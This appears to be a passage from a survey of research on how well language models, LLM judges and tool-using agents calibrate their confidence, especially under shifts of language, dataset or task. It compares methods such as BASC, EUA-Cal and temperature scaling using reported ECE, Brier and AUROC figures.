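The probe loses much of its advantage in a new language. Confidence appears to predict equally well there, which was almost guaranteed because its only fitted part is a temperature and both columns average over the same three languages. Its performance does vary a good deal between types of task. For Qwen3-Coder, confidence predicted correct verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and only 0.55 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. A probe trained on the puzzles did worse than guessing on the practical tasks, with an AUROC of 0.48.

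Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They trained the choice of a six-dimensional slice so that copying it from one input to another also transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, a probe that used only this slice scored 0.728 in a new language, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Random slices of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the gain doesn't come from using fewer dimensions. The gain didn't carry over to gpt-oss or to the question of whether the program was correct.

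As with pooled severities in image tests, these AUROCs combine two abilities, recognising hard problems and telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem. A score can do well on the first alone, because most programs fail on hard problems. For program correctness in a new language, every method's AUROC fell from between 0.67 and 0.81 when problems were pooled to between 0.58 and 0.64 when only programs for the same problem were compared. Such a score can help a programmer decide which problems need careful testing, but it helps little in choosing among ten candidate programs for one problem.

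### Learning from agreement without labels

Agreement was the best signal in the comparison of reasoning models, but few applications can afford 100 answers to each question. Zollo and colleagues therefore developed a method, BASC, that learns from agreement in advance and needs only one answer per question in use. It works in three steps:

1. Collect unlabelled questions and have the model answer each one twice.
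2. Record whether the two answers agree.
3. Fit a rising step function from some confidence score to the rate of agreement.

Suppose the token probabilities give a confidence of about 0.9 on 100 of these questions, and the second answer agrees with the first on 70 of them. BASC then replaces 0.9 with 0.70. Two answers give little information about any single question, but the pooled rate is a fair estimate of how often the model would give the same answer again on similar questions. A second version trains a small model to predict agreement from the hidden state, then corrects that prediction in the same way.

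Zollo and colleagues tested language shift using mathematics problems in eight languages. They fitted BASC on one group, such as the Romance languages, and tested it on the others. They also tested shifts between two mathematics datasets and among three sets of general questions. Each cell gives ECE and then the Brier score.

| Signal | New language | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
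| Token probabilities | 0.135 / 0.169 | 0.101 / 0.127 | 0.290 / 0.315 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 / 0.195 | 0.135 / 0.150 | 0.398 / 0.409 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.140 / 0.153 | 0.180 / 0.257 |
| BASC on a learned score | 0.076 / 0.139 | 0.095 / 0.126 | 0.157 / 0.244 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 / 0.079 | 0.035 / 0.066 | 0.141 / 0.184 |

In a new language, BASC with a learned score improved on token probabilities without needing labels, with an ECE of about 0.08 against 0.14 and a Brier score of 0.14 against 0.17. But in language models too, a fixed correction fitted to one kind of input can fail on another. On two mathematics sets, the ECE of BASC with a learned score roughly doubled, from 0.046 to 0.095, when the fitting data came from the other set. The ECE of BASC on token probabilities tripled, from 0.045 to 0.140, which was worse than with no correction.

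The method's statistical guarantee covers only how well the confidence matches the agreement among the model's answers, and it doesn't hold under shift. If the model repeats its answer 90% of the time on questions it gets right 60% of the time, BASC will correctly predict the 90%, but the confidence will be 0.30 too high. Kirsch and Gal raised the same objection to estimating errors from disagreement between networks. On the general questions, even using agreement among 100 answers as the confidence gave an ECE of 0.14, probably because a model that gets a fact wrong tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

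### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge and on two other multiple-choice sets, SciQ (science) and CommonsenseQA. The increase in difficulty from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge is the closest these experiments come to a graded shift, though it has only two levels.

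The EUA-Cal method is based on the observation that a model's calibration is best early in training, and that further training adds a little accuracy but makes the model much more confident. It saves a copy of the model from the point where its ECE on validation data is lowest, then trains the model to the end with two extra penalties. One keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the early copy. The other keeps them close to probabilities based on how near each example lies to the centre of each class in the early copy's features. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent.

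| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning: ECE | EUA-Cal: accuracy | EUA-Cal: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (no shift) | 92.8 | 6.54 | 92.7 | 1.67 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 6.72 | 92.2 | 2.50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 18.25 | 77.6 | 9.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 | 25.42 | 73.1 | 12.48 |

If the ordinary model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99%, 99%, 98% and 97%. Accuracy fell by 21 points from the first row to the last, but confidence fell by only 2. Image networks under blur and satellite models under cloud showed the same pattern.

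The change of dataset may not be the cause, however. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its accuracy was 81.3% and its ECE was 17.24%, only a percentage point lower than after training on the easy questions. Nearly all of the miscalibration on the hard questions was therefore present without any shift. A model that is about 98% confident on every question will look well calibrated on easy questions and badly calibrated on hard ones. Comparisons between datasets can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty unless they include a control like this one.

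The shift made EUA-Cal's calibration worse. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.60% when it was trained on those questions and 9.25% when it was trained on the easy ones. It still had the lowest ECE of the 12 methods on two of the three new sets and was a close second on the third. Xie and colleagues also tested EUA-Cal at rising levels of corruption, but only on images. In those tests, it had a lower ECE than most of the other methods.

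### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This training uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving each possible token a probability equal to its true frequency. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning that rewards responses that people prefer or that are correct.

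According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, and post-training worsens their calibration even where it raises accuracy. The conversational format explains some of this, because a model is more confident in an answer that appears as its own than in the same answer from a user. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty.

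A model's calibration depends heavily on the reward used to train it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.6 whether the model states 60% or 95% confidence, so training does not favour the accurate figure. If the reward also subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in a Brier score, the average is 0.36 for a model that states 60% and 0.24 for one that states 95%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards on three small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily produced less of it.

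*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared ways of training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, gave an ECE of 0.034 and an error AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning did worse on both measures, with 0.135 and 0.809. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration that the earlier training had damaged. However, Xie and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also produces overconfidence if it goes on too long.

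Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy.

These results all concern calibration on ordinary benchmarks. The closest evidence about shift comes from *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which reworded questions without changing their meaning. The chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the rewording than the base version, which was already well calibrated on individual wordings. This suggests that post-training can make a model's confidence depend more on superficial features of the input, but both versions date from 2023.

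### Recalibrating a judge

Companies increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. If they use the judge's probabilities to choose which answers a person reviews, those probabilities need to be calibrated. A natural approach is to fit a correction on one kind of task and reuse it on others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this approach on 1,176 transfers from one task to another, using 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summarising and programming. Each judge stated a probability that an answer was correct.

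The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small judges. Before correction, the average Brier score across these transfers was 0.414. The last column gives the share of transfers in which correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
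| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task helped more than any correction fitted on another task. Platt scaling transfers badly because, unlike temperature scaling, it can shift every probability up or down to match the accuracy on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, Platt scaling gave nearly the same probability to every answer.

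These judges were poor to begin with. Always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the best correction only lowered their average score to 0.243. Most of the benefit therefore came from pulling extreme probabilities towards 50%. Temperature scaling left the error AUROC at 0.611 because it doesn't change how the judgments rank by confidence.

Recalibration had less potential to improve the scores of stronger judges and more potential to worsen them. Four newer judges with seven to nine billion parameters scored 0.299 before scaling, and Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the score in 55% of transfers. The one commercial judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.232 before scaling. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052, while fitting on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. Each task had only 40 questions, so single transfers are very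 noisy and only the averages are of much use.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a change in accuracy between tasks predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Detecting the change of task did not help either. A simple text classifier could typically tell two tasks apart perfectly, so importance weighting had no overlap between them to use, and the weighted correction did no better than the unweighted one.

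### Current models and long tasks

Some of the largest recent models can state their confidence quite accurately on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the models gave a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

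A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models gave their answers 25% confidence, as for a guess, but were right more often than that. They were therefore underconfident, a small example of how unfamiliar questions don't always lead to wrong answers.

Calibration looks worse on more demanding tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that search for evidence before they answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 83% of the time with clean evidence, compared with 98.4% and 81% when the evidence was buried. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident on buried evidence. The audit deliberately varied one aspect of the task,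 which is better than comparing unrelated datasets, but it tested only two levels.

Agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as web search, can be far more overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success after finishing a task. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, but they were still overconfident.

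An inflated estimate can still rank errors well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave difficult research questions to agents built on five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The agents could use up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, this confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining several signals didn't help.

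The reason seems to be that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, with an average of 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a weak predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

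This experiment does have a finely divided scale, but it measures progress through a task, not distance from the training data. The experiment shows when confidence becomes informative, which for these agents was too late to avoid much of the work wasted on a failed attempt. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than stopping it partway. This approach suits research questions, which an agent can attempt again, but not tasks in which an early step deletes a file or sends a payment.
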